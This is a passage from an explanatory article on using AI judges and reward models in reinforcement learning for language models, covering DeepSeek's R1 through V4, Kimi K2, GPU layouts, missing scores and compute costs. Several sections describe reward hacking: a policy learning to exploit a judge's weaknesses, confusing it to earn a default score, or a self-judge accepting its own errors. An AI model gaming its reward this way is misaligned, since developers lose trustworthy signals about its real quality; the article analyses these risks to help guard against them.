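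The benchmark results have a similar weakness. R1 scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 85.5 for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's own judging prompt to create the preference labels, so R1 may have learned partly what that prompt rewards. Human votes are better evidence. In votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, R1 tied for first place after an adjustment for style.

DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3 to filter fine-tuning data, which is less risky. When a rule could not check a reasoning answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer, and DeepSeek kept only the answers that passed. The judge can still let errors into the data, but the policy isn't trained against it for thousands of steps, so it has less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

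### V3.2 and V4: the judge returns

By December 2025, an AI judge was part of DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage that combined reasoning, tasks using software tools, and general prompts. DeepSeek scored the first two with rules. It scored the general prompts with a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment instead of only producing a number, and each prompt had its own rubric. Like the developers of the Indic model, DeepSeek used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

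*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this requires only a small set of human annotations. The company used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different fields, then trained the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them.

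| Model | Tasks that a program can check | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rules | Left out |
| R1 | Rules | Two reward models, for the last 400 steps |
| V3.2 | Rules | Generative judge with a rubric for each prompt |
| V4 | Rules and tests | The policy as its own judge, with rubrics |

V4's design removes the need for a second set of weights, but judging still takes computing time. The design also brings back the risk that a model will accept its own mistakes. DeepSeek calls the scores "highly robust" and credits the model's reasoning ability. The Meta experiment is a reason for caution, since reasoning did not stop GPT-OSS-120B from accepting an invented rule.

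DeepSeek has continued to expand this part of training. When it announced V4.1-Flash in September 2026, it attributed the model's results partly to "larger-scale RL post-training" (DeepSeek, 2026).

### What has to run, and where

Reinforcement learning with a separate judge needs several other models on the same GPU cluster. One copy of the policy writes answers, and another learns from them. If training penalises movement away from the starting point, it also needs a frozen reference model. The older method PPO usually adds a value model to estimate future reward, but GRPO does not.

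The weights of a large judge can take up too much GPU memory. R1's helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the reward model's weights would take up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB available on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the policy out of GPU memory after it had generated answers, loaded the reward and reference models to process the answers, then removed those models to make room for training.

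An answer goes through several steps before it receives a reward. The software converts the policy's tokens to text, because the judge may divide text into tokens differently. It may also remove part of the answer, as DeepSeek did when it gave the helpfulness reward model only R1's final summary, not its reasoning. It then inserts the text into the judge's prompt with any rubric or reference answer, and sends the prompt to a server that runs the judge. A parser extracts the score from the reply. With GRPO, the policy can't learn from any answer in a group until all of them have been scored, because each answer's advantage depends on the group's average score.

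*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the system behind the open-source training library verl, lets developers decide which models share GPUs and which get their own. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how both layouts waste capacity. If the stages take turns on the same GPUs, most of the cluster is nearly idle while the last few long answers finish. If each stage has its own GPUs, the training GPUs sit idle until enough scores arrive, and the judge's workload rises and falls with the policy's output.

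The PivotRL system moves GPUs between writing, judging and training during a run. It keeps copies of the policy and the judge in the cluster's ordinary memory, so a GPU can load either one within seconds. On 128 GPUs, it processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as much work in the same time as the fixed shared layout, and 1.50 to 1.95 times as much as the fixed separate one. But it needs its own scheduler, monitor and planner, which add more software that can fail.

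### Slow, missing and unreadable scores

A judge that fails only occasionally can still affect many groups. If failures are independent, the chance that a group of eight answers lacks at least one score is

1 − (1 − f)⁸

where f is the failure rate per answer. This gives 8% of groups at a failure rate of 1%. At the 5–10% that Meta's reasoning judges showed before reinforcement learning, it gives 34–57%.

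The software then has to handle the missing score. Suppose that all eight answers deserve 0.8, but one judgment times out and the program records a zero. Every advantage would have been zero without the timeout, but now the unjudged answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so training strongly penalizes an answer that was as good as the rest.

Discarding answers when the judge times out can leave too many short ones, because long answers take longer to judge. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a closely related problem in writing answers. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, and restarting unfinished answers from scratch favours short ones because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. If 95% of 1,000-token answers finish without interruption, only about 60% of 10,000-token answers do (0.95¹⁰). DeepSeek saves every token as the model writes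 it, so that an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped.

Retrying the judge avoids some of this bias but makes the whole group wait. A default score avoids the wait, but the policy may learn to exploit it. If an unreadable verdict earns 0.5 and a poor answer earns 0.2, a policy that can't write a good answer gains by confusing the judge or making it run out of space. The default therefore needs to be no higher than a poor answer's score. The failure rate also needs to be tracked separately, because a sudden rise may mean the policy has found such a trick.

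### Which judge gave this score?

If the average reward rises on the day someone edits the judge's prompt, the reward curve can't show whether the policy improved or the judge became more lenient. A team that has saved the answers and the old prompt can find out by scoring the same answers with both prompts.

A provider's changes to a commercial model can cause the same confusion even if the team changes nothing. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that from 04:00 UTC on the 14th it would send requests for "deepseek-v4-pro" to V4.1-Flash until it launched V4.1-Pro. Any training run that used this service as its judge would then have had a new judge under the old name, and could expect another change later. Running a fixed copy of an open model avoids this.

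Researchers can also do the work that needs an outside model before training starts. For *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a rubric of three to five weighted criteria for each prompt. A program checked the number of criteria and their weights, and the researchers then left the rubrics unchanged for the whole run. Anyone repeating the work still needs the saved rubrics, because DeepSeek has since retired V4-Flash and now sends requests for it to V4.1-Flash.

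The software also has to account for the policy's version. *ReFlow* (2026) explains that many recent systems save time by training on answers from earlier versions of the policy, so one batch can contain answers from several versions. Correcting for this requires each answer's probability under the version that wrote it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one such correction, which ignores answers with a negative advantage if the policy now differs too much from the version that wrote them.

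Each score comes from a particular combination of parts, so recording each part's version separately is not enough. A useful record keeps together the answer, the policy version, the full judge configuration (weights, prompt, rubric, sampling settings and parser), the judge's raw reply and the final score. In V4's design, the judge changes whenever the policy does, so a team also needs to score old and new answers with the same saved version of the judge, much as Zhou did.

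### What a judge costs

Liu and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how much compute their reasoning judges required. They trained each policy on four servers with eight A100 GPUs each and ran the judge on four more. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, and the judges also had to be trained.

| Task | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the judge, 2–3 passes through the data | 8 × 20–30 | 160–240 |
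| Reinforcement learning for the judge, 100–200 steps | 32 × 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
| Training the policy | 32 × 120 | 3,840 |
| Running the judge | 32 × 120 | 3,840 |
| **Total** | | **8,480–9,200** |

The judge accounts for 55–58% of the total, even without counting GPT-OSS-120B's labeling of the judge's training data. A team can train a judge once and use it to train several policies, as the Meta researchers did, but has to run it for each one. The figures count all the hours the GPUs were reserved, including any idle time.

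Retraining a judge of this kind would take 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or about 10–20% as much as the policy run. A developer who retrained it several times to keep up with the policy would soon double the budget, which makes DeepSeek's objection to retraining easier to understand.

Pairwise judging costs much more. Scoring eight answers one at a time takes eight judgments. To compare every pair, the judge has to match each of the eight against the other seven, which gives 56 combinations, but each pair appears twice in that count, so

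8 × 7 / 2 = 28

comparisons are necessary. With 16 answers, the number rises to 120. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel a preference for the first or second position, doubles it again.

The Meta researchers found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. The number of judgments rose only 3.5-fold, but training time probably grew more because the judge also has to read two answers for each comparison. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take 30 days and about 46,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reports 41,000 GPU-hours for training R1, a far larger model, though on faster GPUs. Because pairwise training took so long, the Meta team kept its pairwise experiments small.

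Comparing each answer with one fixed answer instead would need only eight comparisons. But once the policy beats the fixed answer every time, all the rewards are equal and the policy can learn nothing more from them.

Rubrics also multiply the number of calls. Scoring eight answers on 30 criteria, with a separate call for each criterion, takes 240 calls. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), judging took up most of a 26-hour training run, even though each step involved only six answers to a single prompt. The researchers had already moved the judge to a fast outside service, which also freed their one GPU for the policy. Marking the whole rubric in one call takes less compute, but it made the smaller judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments more permissive.

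Other teams also use much of their hardware for judging. *RLAR* (2026) used eight GPUs for training and eight of an older type for the reward models. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the judge had 235 billion parameters, while the model learning to write rubrics had 30 billion.

### Why developers still use judges

A policy trained with rules alone can improve only at what the rules measure. Of the about 146,000 prompts in R1's reinforcement learning data, 66,000 were general requests, such as creative writing, editing and role-play, that no simple program can score. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

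People could not have scored the answers during training. Each step of R1-Zero's training took about 69 seconds and produced 512 answers. At two minutes per answer, about 900 people would have had to work at the same time to keep up. One human judgment for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would also have cost about $3.6 million, at the $0.67 per comparison that Lee and colleagues estimated for summaries. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of the whole run at $202,000.

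In practice, developers who want to use human feedback train a reward model on it in advance, which is also a second AI system. For open-ended tasks, the realistic alternative to an AI judge is therefore usually a different kind of AI judge or no reinforcement learning on those tasks. Supervised fine-tuning can cover some of them, as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest, but only if good example answers exist.

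DeepSeek's change of approach fits this reasoning. It kept rules where they worked well and added judges for the remaining tasks, first briefly and then as a regular part of training. Zhao and colleagues, who built PivotRL, report that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also use generative reward models.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had earlier tried to make self-judging safer by combining it with tasks that have known answers. According to its report *Kimi K2* (2025), the model used written rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts. It also trained on problems that a program could check, and Moonshot used those results to keep updating the judge as the policy changed. This method needs no separate judge model, and the checkable problems give the judge some outside evidence. Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, in which true answers on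 1% of prompts largely prevented a collapse, suggests that even a small amount of such evidence can help.

But their true answers came from the same kind of problem that the policy was learning to solve, whereas Moonshot relies on a judge's skill with mathematics or code carrying over to essays and advice. Checking a judge against a mathematics answer key can't show that it overrates a confident tone in an essay. Moonshot tried to block some tricks directly, with rules against opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. It acknowledges in its report that the rubrics may still favour answers that sound certain when the question calls for doubt.
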